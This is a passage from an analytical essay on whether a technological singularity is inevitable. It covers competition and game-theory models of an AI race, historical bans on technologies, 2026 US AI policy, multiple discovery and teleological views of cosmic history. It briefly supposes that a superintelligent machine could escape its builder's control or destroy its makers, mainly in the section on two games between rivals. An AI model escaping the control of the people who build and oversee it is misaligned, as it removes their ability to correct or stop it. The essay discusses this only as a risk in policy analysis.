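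Yet Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He cited a proposed guideline that engineers should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and a design that would make self-copying machines fetch their copying instructions from a secure central computer. He concluded that he and Joy disagreed only about how broad a ban should be. That is a large concession for someone who thinks progress unstoppable, because a self-copying machine would presumably be useful to somebody too. If a narrow ban can hold despite competition, competition does not guarantee that people will build everything they can.

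His other two objections hold only in some circumstances. A country commits economic suicide only if it stops while others continue. If they all stop, each loses the benefits of the technology but none falls behind. Research can go underground if it fits into a college laboratory, as Kurzweil expected of engineered germs, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. The objection about secret research becomes stronger once someone has trained a model, because the finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

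### How competition selects technologies

Dafoe offers a more general theory, in which technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Historians who study inventions closely usually find people making choices, while those who look at thousands of years find trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Dafoe thinks both are right about what they study. A small group can use whatever technology it likes, but a way of life needs resources to last and spread, and sooner or later it has to compete for them. When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must copy it or lose ground.

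Dafoe's main example is Japan. During their roughly 250 years in power, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says Japan lost the technology, since Japanese craftsmen kept making some matchlock guns throughout the period. But the country did fall far behind in weapons, and foreign power forced it to change course.

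The example supports the theory, but it also shows that the theory leaves room for a society to go its own way for as long as two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could do so only because it was an island. An outside rival ended Japan's isolation, but a worldwide agreement would have no outside rivals. It could still fail if one member secretly broke it and became strong enough to coerce the rest.

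Competition of this kind also selects technologies that help the groups that adopt them, so it would not favour a machine that destroyed its makers. But if the machine destroyed everyone else too, no cautious group would be left to benefit from the mistake, so the groups would have to foresee the danger. Dafoe points out that people often anticipate the results of competition instead of waiting for them, as when engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel rather than crash a series of aircraft. The same foresight might lead rivals to avoid a technology they expected to kill them.

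Dafoe leaves room for individuals to affect the outcome. He explained his own move to DeepMind partly by saying that at pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few people. He also notes that military competition has declined in modern times, although warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence governments.

### Two games between rivals

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when competition leads to building. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to build a superintelligent machine or hold back. The table gives A's payoffs in two games, with higher numbers better, and B's payoffs mirror A's. The games differ only in the payoff for building alone.

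| A's choice | First game, B holds back | First game, B builds | Second game, B holds back | Second game, B builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Build | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the first game, A does better by building, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by building instead of 3, and if B builds, A gets 2 instead of 1. Game theorists call building the dominant strategy. The same holds for B, so both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is probably what most people have in mind when they call an AI race unstoppable. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

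In the second game, a lone builder gets only 2, perhaps because the machine is likely to escape the builder's control. If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2. Mutual restraint is now stable because neither side gains by abandoning it. Mutual building is also stable, because a side that holds back alone still gets only 1. Which outcome occurs depends on how much the sides trust each other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect an average of 1 + 2*p* from holding back and 2 from building, so A should hold back if *p* is more than one half. If a lone builder got 2.5 instead, *p* would have to exceed two thirds.

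The beliefs that matter most are about what happens to a builder who wins. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 and winning is worth 4, unless it leads to disaster, which has probability *q*. Someone who values the disaster at 0 will prefer mutual restraint to winning only if *q* is above 25%. Someone who values it at −96 will prefer restraint if *q* is above 1%. Two people who agree about the odds of disaster can therefore disagree about whether mutual restraint is better than winning.

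People often say that if the West doesn't build superintelligence, China will. Borretti replies that if people in the West can understand why it would be catastrophic, people in China can too, and that neither side has any interest in destroying itself.

This is a good answer as far as the incentives go, but it requires both sides to believe in the danger and to know that the other does. If B thinks the danger is imaginary, B is still playing the first game and will build. A must then choose between 1 and 2, and will also build, however frightened A is. Each side's choice depends on what it believes about the danger, so rivals who wrongly think the danger is small will race into a disaster. People in both countries, including people who build AI, disagree about how large it is.

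Even if both sides fear a disaster, that may not be enough to stop them from building. A disaster would presumably strike everyone, including a rival who had held back. If B is going to build anyway, and A's joining in doesn't add to the danger, A does better by building, because A then shares the gains if things go well. This may be why some people who fear superintelligence are working on it. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged a slower pace but kept building, they acted as players in the second game would if they did not trust each other, though people can also call for a slowdown without meaning it.

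Inspections can raise *p*, which supplies some of the missing trust. Many rivals also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the other for cheating. Punishment works less well in a race whose first winner might gain a permanent lead, because such a lead would leave no later round in which to punish anyone.

### Cases of restraint

Governments have tried to hold back several technologies, with mixed results.

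| Technology | What governments did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many countries banned the cloning of babies after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. The United Nations called for a ban in 2005. | Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. |
| Biological weapons | The United States renounced them in 1969. A treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. | The United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. |
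| Nuclear power | Germany decided in 2011 to give it up and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. | Other countries, above all China, went on building reactors. |
| Nuclear weapons | A treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. | Nine countries have them. The world's stock fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports of strong encryption and in 1993 proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials read protected messages. | The government had given up the chip by 1996 and relaxed the export rules in 2000. |

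Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think these cases fit a simple pattern. They argue that people can give up a technology when something else does the job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Countries without nuclear power can burn coal or gas. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. *The future of AI is already written* concludes that when a technology promises quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, restraint can delay it but not prevent it. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can dam for a while but not turn back. It also makes a separate argument from how often different people make the same discovery at about the same time.

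Human cloning is the obvious counterexample. They reply that a clone would take decades to grow up and give anyone an advantage, and that only about one human generation has passed since cloning became feasible. The reply is fair, so cloning is weak evidence about technologies that give an advantage at once. Biological weapons, which they do not mention, fit their pattern fairly well too. Germs act slowly and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones. The Soviet biological weapons programme also shows that a large state can secretly break a treaty for nearly twenty years if nobody inspects its laboratories.

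Some of their other examples are weaker. Catholic rulers who censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries wanted to control what people printed and were happy to use presses themselves. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery to keep its lead in using it. American officials wanted strong encryption for themselves and tried to limit everyone else's. These were attempts to monopolize a technology or control its use, and their failure shows that useful knowledge spreads. They are poor evidence about whether people can agree not to develop a technology at all, because nobody was trying to do that.

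Nuclear weapons are a more important example. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Borretti notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia all once wanted them. None of the three built any, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, yet they spread much less than people had feared, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union protected their allies and pressed them not to build their own.

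This success is less encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent a singularity. The treaty recognized the five countries that already had nuclear weapons and was meant to keep the number small, but a singularity may need only one successful builder. The closest parallel would be an agreement that prevented the first atomic bomb. No such agreement existed in 1945, so we don't know whether one would have worked.

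Barnett and colleagues also risk making their claim impossible to refute. Whenever restraint has held, a defender can say that the technology had a substitute, that its advantages would come too slowly or that not enough time has passed. To avoid this, they would have to classify technologies before looking at what happened to them. Very few technologies have offered an immediate, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage, so the historical record contains few cases that could count for or against the claim.

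### Whether restraint can only delay

Bostrom (2009) gives a more careful version of the same idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture does not depend on competition. If nobody pays for one line of research, progress elsewhere will gradually make it easier, until it takes only a tiny effort or someone reaches the same capability by another route.

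Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. A lasting ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second, so the conjecture assumes that such a ban must fail without showing why.

His reason for thinking that neglected technologies get easier to develop is still good, and it counts against any ban that has to last for centuries. But by the same reasoning, people should also develop better ways of detecting forbidden work. Whether a ban becomes harder or easier to enforce depends on which improves faster, the means of detection or the means of doing the forbidden work.

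The condition that efforts do not cease also matters. Bostrom's paper discusses four kinds of future for humanity, and three of them are extinction, repeated collapse and a plateau. He adds that even if the condition holds, obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it. Someone could accept the whole conjecture and still expect that people will know how to start an intelligence explosion but will not start one.

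The claim that restraint only delays a technology can seem to follow from simple arithmetic. If restraint keeps the chance of a singularity down to 2% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of one within the century is about 87%. Over many centuries, it approaches 100%.

This calculation assumes that the attempt goes on forever. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of something that ends it permanently, such as human extinction, an irreversible industrial collapse or a worldwide ban that nobody ever breaks. Each year, the 2% chance of a singularity is four times the chance of a permanent end. The eventual probability of a singularity is therefore 80%, and the probability within the first century is 74%.

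Slowing development therefore makes a singularity less likely as well as later. If stricter rules cut its yearly chance from 2% to 0.5%, the eventual probability falls from 80% to 50%, because a singularity and a permanent end to the attempt are then equally likely to come first. Some risk of failure remains even if the yearly chance rises as the technology gets easier, as a believer in completion might object. If a singularity became certain after fifty years at the original rates, there would still be a 14% chance that something had ended the attempt before then.

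The yearly chance could also fall. If it began at 2% and each year's figure were 5% lower than the last (2%, 1.9%, 1.805% and so on), the probability of a singularity ever happening would be only about 33%, even if nothing else ended the attempt. The chance could fall like this if a ban gained authority as it aged, as the refusal to use nuclear weapons in war seems to have done since 1945. All these rates are invented for illustration, and nobody knows the real ones. The "only delays" claim is strictly true only if the yearly chances never shrink too fast and nothing ever ends the attempt.

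Borretti objects to the word "inevitable" because almost anything will happen over a long enough future, including human extinction. He suggests saying "*n*-inevitable" instead, meaning inevitable within *n* years. He thinks people slide from the claim that machines will surpass us within a million years to the claim that we might as well build them today. He compares this to reasoning that because we will die some day, we may as well die now.

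### What governments did in 2026

In 2026 the American government showed that it could stop a leading company from deploying a finished model, despite the model's commercial value and the competition it faced. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The government also got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6.

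Stopping deployment is easier than stopping development. A company that withdraws a model from its customers still has the model and knows how to make a better one. AI systems already do part of the research on their successors, so an intelligence explosion could begin inside a laboratory that sold nothing to the public. Controlling sales would not be enough to prevent one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed warning signs, and would pause work on advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That ban would target the mechanism Good described, but lawmakers would have to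 decide how much machine help to allow. An American law would also leave Vinge's "someone else" free to continue abroad unless other countries passed their own laws.

The new US rules on chips affect AI development abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has since 19 November required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting such chips overseas because they could not import them. The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

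If Moonshot is right, a government can slow another country's developers by controlling what they need. But the chip rules, like Britain's old ban on exporting machinery, only protect the leader's advantage. In terms of the two games, they make it harder for one player to build but give neither a reason to hold back. The dependence on a few kinds of chip could also make an agreement between the two countries easier to check, because inspectors would know which chips to count.

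## Inventions made more than once

Competition gives people a reason to build a technology, but someone still has to work out how. Barnett and colleagues argue that someone almost always will, because the "tech tree", the network of inventions that depend on earlier inventions, is "discovered, not forged". Their evidence is that independent inventors often produce the same thing at almost the same time, and that isolated societies arrive at the same basic techniques. They compare this to unrelated animals evolving similar eyes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. In their view, these technologies include machines that can do every human job. Designing machines is one of those jobs, so Good's argument could start from there, although such machines would not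 yet be a singularity.

Many people independently noticed repeated discoveries long before AI. Merton (1963), a sociologist of science, noted that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing them out for a century and a half. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?" Merton went further in 1961, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, extended the idea to technology. His essay *Progression of the Inevitable* treats repeated invention as one of three signs of inevitability, along with trends that persist despite attempts to change them and similar sequences of inventions on separate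 continents.

One of Merton's examples was the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Others later made them again, including Georg Ohm, who published his law of electrical resistance in 1827, about 46 years after Cavendish had found it. Cavendish was therefore not essential to the discovery. But physicists did without the law in the meantime, so the case does not suggest that discoveries arrive as soon as they can.

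### What the tech tree can and cannot predict

Inventions depend on earlier ones. Étienne Fortier-Dubois, writing in *Asterisk*, has charted more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections between them. But a connection shows only what an invention needed. Telescopes need lenses, for example, but we can't infer from the existence of lenses that anybody had made a telescope. Europeans were wearing spectacles by about 1300, and the first known telescopes date from 1608, although lens makers also improved their craft in between.

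Barnett and colleagues say that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. But companies were already spending heavily on larger language models during that short gap. Fortier-Dubois gives an example of a much longer gap. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after the first mechanical clocks. Earlier hourglasses may have been lost, but the known gap is well over a thousand years. He also says that nobody can use his chart to predict the next big technology.

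### The telephone, aluminium and the Aztecs

The telephone is a famous case of simultaneous invention. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the US patent office. Clerks recorded Bell's patent application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat, a notice that he was still working on an invention, as the thirty-ninth. Historians dispute how independent the two men were. The patent examiner later swore that he had shown Bell Gray's caveat, contradicting his earlier statement, and in March Bell transmitted his first clear sentence with a liquid transmitter like the one Gray had described. Even if Bell did borrow from Gray, Gray had the idea independently. Both men had been working on the same commercial problem, how to send several telegraph messages along one wire.

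Aluminium is a better example. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract the metal with electricity, and factories still use it. But they shared much of the same scientific background. Héroult had read a French chemist's book on aluminium as a teenager, and Hall's chemistry professor had studied in Germany. Their success shows that two people with similar knowledge and the same goal can find the same method, but not what people with a different science would have found.

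Barnett and colleagues use the Aztecs as their example of a people with a different science, and compare them with the Spanish who arrived in 1519. Some of the parallels are wrong. They list the concept of zero among the ideas both societies developed independently, but Spain got it from India by way of the Arab world. They also say both had standing professional armies, but the Aztecs mostly called up commoners for each campaign.

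They also include the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply for the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and philosophy, Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but built no carts or wagons. Historians often blame the lack of animals to pull them. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas. Terrain may matter more, since canoes could supply the Aztecs' island capital and Inca roads included flights of steps. Neither explanation supports the idea of a fixed tech tree. If carts would have been useful, people who already had wheels failed to invent them for centuries. If not, what a society invents depends on where it lives, so there is no single sequence for everyone.

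Other sequences of inventions differ too. The Incas ran an empire with knotted cords instead of writing, and much of sub-Saharan Africa went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age. People can also lose a technique. Drago mentions a Greek machine from the second century BC that calculated the movements of the heavens and had no equal in complexity until at least the fourteenth century.

Societies do sometimes converge, since farming, cities and states arose separately on several continents. But the Industrial Revolution happened once, and other countries then copied it. History therefore provides no test of whether isolated societies would all invent computers, let alone machines that improve themselves.

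### Chance and the number of attempts

An invention can be made more than once by chance, without being inevitable. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one at random. Several men will reach for the same apple in some cases, and some apples will be left untouched. The apples represent discoveries within reach, and the men's hands represent attempts that succeed unless someone else gets there first.

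If the attempts are independent and every discovery is equally attractive, the number of attempts per discovery follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the probability that a discovery receives exactly *k* attempts is

*P*(*k*) = *m*^*k*·exp(−*m*)/*k*!

where *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*, and 0! is 1. The probability that nobody makes the discovery is therefore exp(−*m*), and the probability that exactly one person does is *m*·exp(−*m*).

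| Average attempts | Nobody makes it | One person makes it | Several people make it | Multiples among discoveries that people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

Historians can observe only the last column, since they cannot list discoveries that nobody made. With an average of one attempt per possible discovery, people would miss 37% of everything within reach, yet 42% of the discoveries in the records would be multiples, which would look like strong evidence of inevitability. With an average of five attempts, people would miss less than 1%. The share of multiples therefore reflects how many attempts people made.

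Price compared his apple model with Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries. For 1,000 apples and an average of one picker per apple, the formula gives 184 doubles, 61 triples, 15 quadruples and 3 quintuples. Merton's list has 179, 51, 17 and 6. The agreement is good up to quintuples, but Merton's list has 11 discoveries with six or more discoverers, and the formula predicts fewer than one.

The psychologist Dean Simonton later found a Poisson pattern in a larger collection of 1,546 cases. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable, as they would be if each invention "just had to happen". But interchangeable inventors do not make an invention inevitable. The number of jackpot winners in a lottery also roughly follows a Poisson distribution. A jackpot shared by three people shows that many people bought tickets, but not that someone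 had to win, since in other weeks nobody does.

More recent data do not fit the formula as well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, treat papers as versions of one discovery when they independently replace the same earlier work in later citations. In 624 such cases from 1900 to 2020, and in older lists, the number of discoverers follows a power law, with a few discoveries attracting far more people than Price's model predicts. The attempts are also not independent, and if researchers crowd around some discoveries, they neglect others. Suppose half the apples attract 1.9 hands on average and the other half only 0.1. The average across all the apples is still one, but people miss 53% of them instead of 37%.

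### How often people repeat a discovery

Lists of famous multiples do not show how common multiples are. To find out, Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, looked for rivals to each of about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 he found at least a workable earlier description or a serious competing effort, and for 72 he found more than one success or near-success. He often had to judge whether rivals had worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, worked out how to vulcanise rubber only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

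Under Price's model, if 72 multiples among 190 inventions reflect a Poisson process, there were about 0.9 successful attempts per invention on average, and people missed about 41% of comparable inventions during the period. Counting all 105 multiples raises the average to about 1.4 and lowers the missing share to 24%. The model is too crude to take these percentages literally, but they show that people could have missed many inventions even if more than half of the great ones they made had rivals.

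The rates are far lower for ordinary discoveries. Clancy reviews several attempts to measure them in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 American scientists, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result of their current project. Since most projects were unfinished, Clancy doubles this to about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein model, separate teams had worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. Disputes at the US patent office over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of patents.

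Clancy then asks what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of making the discovery each year, the chance that nobody makes it within twenty years is between 54% and 67%. With a 10% chance each year, it falls to 12%. Important problems attract more people, so he concludes that major advances in science and technology are robust to the loss of one discoverer, while minor ones are not. He thinks discoveries are most fragile when nobody can see their importance in advance.

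Merton's supporters can reply that these figures undercount multiples, because researchers stop working on a problem once someone else publishes the answer. Wars and political barriers offer a partial test, since they keep the answer from spreading. During the First World War, researchers on opposing sides increasingly worked on different subjects, judging by the titles of their papers. When the Soviet Union opened up around 1990, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis got help there with a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years, despite asking everyone in America who might have known the answer. Many discoveries are evidently made when no one else is close to making them, even among experts in the same field.

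The importance of advanced AI is obvious, many well-funded teams are pursuing it, and the disappearance of any one of them would probably make little difference. This is the best support that multiple discovery gives to Barnett and colleagues, and it is considerable. But the teams share chips, methods and published research, so, like Vinge's routes, they could all fail together. Nor would any number of teams succeed if intelligence explosions are impossible. Alchemists in China, the Middle East and Europe spent centuries trying to make gold from cheaper metals, using methods that could never have worked.

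### Replaying the history of life

The biological parallel has similar limits. Barnett and colleagues say that the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, evolved "completely independently" into the same camera-like design. The design did evolve separately, but Kelly notes in another essay, The Technium's *Ordained-Becoming (Part 2)*, that the same genes guide eye development in very different animals. Like Hall and Héroult, the two lineages started from a shared inheritance.

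Biologists disagree about how far such convergence goes. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old, and letting it play again. He thought the chance of anything like human intelligence appearing a second time was "vanishingly small". According to *A Convergence of Minds*, Gould took the image from Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist whose work on those fossils he admired. Conway Morris then changed his mind, and by 1998 he was arguing that evolution is highly constrained. In 2003 he published *Life's Solution*, whose subtitle refers to "inevitable humans". He later cited intelligence in octopuses, whales, crows and primates as evidence.

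The biologist Richard Lenski has replayed evolution on a small scale by growing twelve separate populations of initially identical bacteria for tens of thousands of generations. Kelly emphasises that the populations developed similar traits through changes in roughly the same parts of their DNA. Another result favours Gould, because one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen after more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted that population from frozen samples, only bacteria from its later generations evolved the ability again, apparently because they had inherited mutations that made it possible. Both biologists can therefore be partly right, since some traits appear in nearly every replay and others depend on accidents.

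Eyes have evolved independently dozens of times, so it is reasonable to expect them wherever animals move around in the light. The same reasoning cannot support a singularity, which has never happened. Even a species capable of advanced technology has evolved only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows. That single case is weak evidence of how likely such a species was to evolve, because only a species of that kind could ask the question, however rare such species are. Octopuses make it more plausible that intelligent brains can evolve by several routes, but they have not developed advanced technology.

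### Whether successful science had to reach its results

Philosophers have a similar debate about scientific knowledge. In 2000 Ian Hacking asked whether any successful investigation of the same subject would have reached the same results. Inevitabilists think it would. The physicist Sheldon Glashow, for instance, believed that intelligent aliens anywhere would arrive at the same physics as ours. Contingentists think a different science could have been just as successful. Andrew Pickering, a sociologist and historian of science, argued that physicists in the 1970s could have developed a successful physics without quarks, the particles that make up protons.

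Neither side can rerun history to test its view. Inevitabilists often challenge contingentists to produce an equally good alternative to modern physics. The philosopher Léna Soler rejects the demand because developing such an alternative might take as many people and as much money as physics has taken. Her reply is fair, but it leaves contingentists without much direct evidence. One of their better cases is the physicist David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which gives particles definite positions and makes the same predictions as the standard theory. The philosopher James Cushing argued that it could have become the standard theory if history had gone a little differently.

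If Cushing is right, engineers would have built the same transistors even if physicists had believed something quite different about atoms. A technology can therefore be more robust than the theory behind it, which supports Barnett and colleagues. But even the strictest inevitabilists claim only that people who successfully investigate a question will get a certain answer. They don't claim that people will ask the question, pay for the research or build anything with the answer.

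### Order, form and use

Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones and that competition matters, but he argues that people still choose which available technologies to develop first. Nobody has to build bigger arrows before bigger shields, and in principle defences against computer attacks could come before the attacks. His main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal. He also points to decisions in AI. Google published the design behind modern language models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. The size of the effect is a guess, but if he is even roughly right, the timing depended on people's choices, though this does not show that the technology would never have come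 otherwise.

He also complains that the tech tree theory, like the claim that restraint can only delay a technology, cannot be refuted, because its defenders can always ask for more time. Wheeled vehicles are common in Mexico City today, but the Spanish introduced them, so they are no evidence that the Aztecs would eventually have built carts.

In an internet forum discussion, one critic of Mechanize stressed how much can depend on a single person. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Had he reported an attack, a nuclear war might have followed and ended most research, including AI research. The critic also noted that printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it changed Europe much more than China, partly because an alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese characters do. Another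 participant answered that full automation will come anyway unless a catastrophe prevents it, but that societies can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits. The exception for catastrophes is a large one, because it means full automation is not inevitable but depends on avoiding them.

The form of AI matters more for a singularity than who owns it. Drago wants developers to concentrate on systems that help people with their work instead of replacing them. Barnett and colleagues reply with the example of cleaning. A better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. This is a good reason to expect demand for autonomous machines, but it rests on profit and would work equally well if people forged technologies instead of discovering them. It is also weaker for AI research than for cleaning. If a few human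 researchers could direct a vast number of machines, replacing them would save little money, and their employers might prefer to keep them.

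## The singularity as the purpose of the universe

Arguments from competition and repeated invention concern what people will do. Some writers make the larger claim that the singularity is the destiny of nature. They need to propose a mechanism, because it is not obvious how a future event could influence past ones.

### How an end could help to produce what leads to it

Human purposes raise no such puzzle. An architect's plan explains why builders dig a foundation, and the plan exists before the house does. If a god planned the universe, its purposes could work the same way. Writers who don't assume a planner have four main answers to the puzzle.

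| Answer | Example | Ordinary forward causation? | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward causation: a later event causes an earlier one | No confirmed case | No | Earlier events that vary with what people choose later |
| Final condition: physics allows only histories that end in a certain way | A ball that must be back in the hand after two seconds | Yes, if the ending follows from the beginning; no, if it is a separate law | A well-tested law about the ending, or present facts that the beginning cannot explain |
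| Past selection: a thing exists because earlier things of its kind had a certain effect | Hearts, which pump blood | Yes | Ancestors, inheritance and differences in reproduction |
| Stable state: many starting points lead to the same result | A hot drink cooling to room temperature | Yes | Knowledge of the forces at work, or many cases that began differently and converged |

Philosophers disagree about whether backward causation is possible. The usual objection is that someone could wait for the earlier event and then prevent the later one that supposedly caused it. If the earlier event keeps happening even when the later one is prevented, the later one is not its cause. Defenders reply that such attempts at prevention might always fail, so backward causation is at least intelligible. But a future singularity can cause something today only if it is going to occur. Using its influence as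 evidence that it will occur would require finding a present event that nothing else could explain.

A final condition can let us calculate how something began, even though it didn't cause that beginning. If a ball thrown straight up returns to the thrower's hand after two seconds, it must have left at 9.8 metres per second, but the throw still causes the return.

Explanations by past selection or by stable states rely only on ordinary forward causation. Selection explains an effect by earlier cases of the same effect, so it cannot explain the first case of anything, including a singularity. If a singularity were a stable state, it would be robust to disturbances, but that would not give it a purpose.

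### A universe that wakes up

Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a Jesuit and palaeontologist, gave the best-known modern account of a universe with a goal. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published after his death, he argued that matter grows more complex and more conscious as it evolves from atoms to cells to people. He thought human minds then form a thinking layer around the Earth, the "noosphere", which draws together until it reaches a final unity, the Omega Point. He identified this point with Christ. He envisaged a union of persons, not a takeover by machines, although he welcomed early computers as an aid to collective thought.

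Teilhard proposed a mechanism involving two kinds of energy. "Tangential" energy links a thing to others of the same complexity, while "radial" energy draws it towards greater complexity. He held that Omega supplies the attraction and must already exist to do so. Omega therefore acts as a god would, rather than from the future. This makes the explanation intelligible, but it requires evidence of such a god. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in a 1961 review that Teilhard used words like "energy" as metaphors while relying on their scientific authority. Nobody has measured radial energy, and biologists explain the growth of complexity without it.

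In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) tells a similar story about information. Atoms hold it in the first of his six epochs, DNA in the second, brains in the third, and the hardware and software of technology in the fourth. The singularity begins with the fifth epoch, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganises matter for computation until the universe "wakes up". How long this takes depends on whether anything can get around the speed of light, a possibility Kurzweil admits is highly speculative.

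Kurzweil calls the mechanism "indirection", meaning that each epoch uses the previous epoch's ways of processing information to create the next. Evolution guided by DNA produced brains, for example, and brains produced technology. In this account, earlier epochs cause later ones. That explains how each step became possible, but not why it had to follow. Bacteria have had DNA for more than three billion years without evolving brains, and most animals with brains have no technology. The epochs look like a single path because Kurzweil follows only the lineage that led to people, leaving out millions of others.

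Kurzweil also remarks that the laws of physics seem exactly suited to the growth of complexity. He notes that some people see a divine hand in this, but he mentions other explanations. Only a universe that allows observers can contain anyone to notice its laws, and there may be many universes, most of them barren. So the suitability of the laws need not reflect a purpose. Laws that permit computers also don't guarantee a singularity, since the same laws permit nuclear war. Kurzweil has said that he does not base his forecasts on destiny.

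Bess compares this view of history to an acorn growing into an oak. He objects that nobody can verify or falsify it, because that would require seeing the whole of history from outside. The real difficulty is the one Popper illustrated with his caterpillar. Botanists know how acorns develop, and that most never become oaks, because they have watched other acorns, but nobody has watched another universe.

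### The cosmos as an embryo

In *Evo Devo Universe?* (2009), the futurist John Smart turns the comparison with a growing organism into a hypothesis. He distinguishes two kinds of process in living things. Evolutionary processes are random and divergent, while developmental ones are predictable and convergent. Identical twins, for instance, have different fingerprints, but each grows two eyes in the usual places.

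Smart suggests that most of what happens in the universe is evolutionary in this sense, but a few trends may be developmental. His candidates include the accelerating growth of complexity in the second half of the universe's history, the concentration of that complexity in ever smaller regions of space and time, and the rise of technological intelligence on Earth. According to Kurzweil, Smart has described the singularity as the inevitable result of this "compression" of matter, energy, space and time. Smart calls the framework speculative and writes "evo devo" without a hyphen to distinguish it from the established biology of that name.

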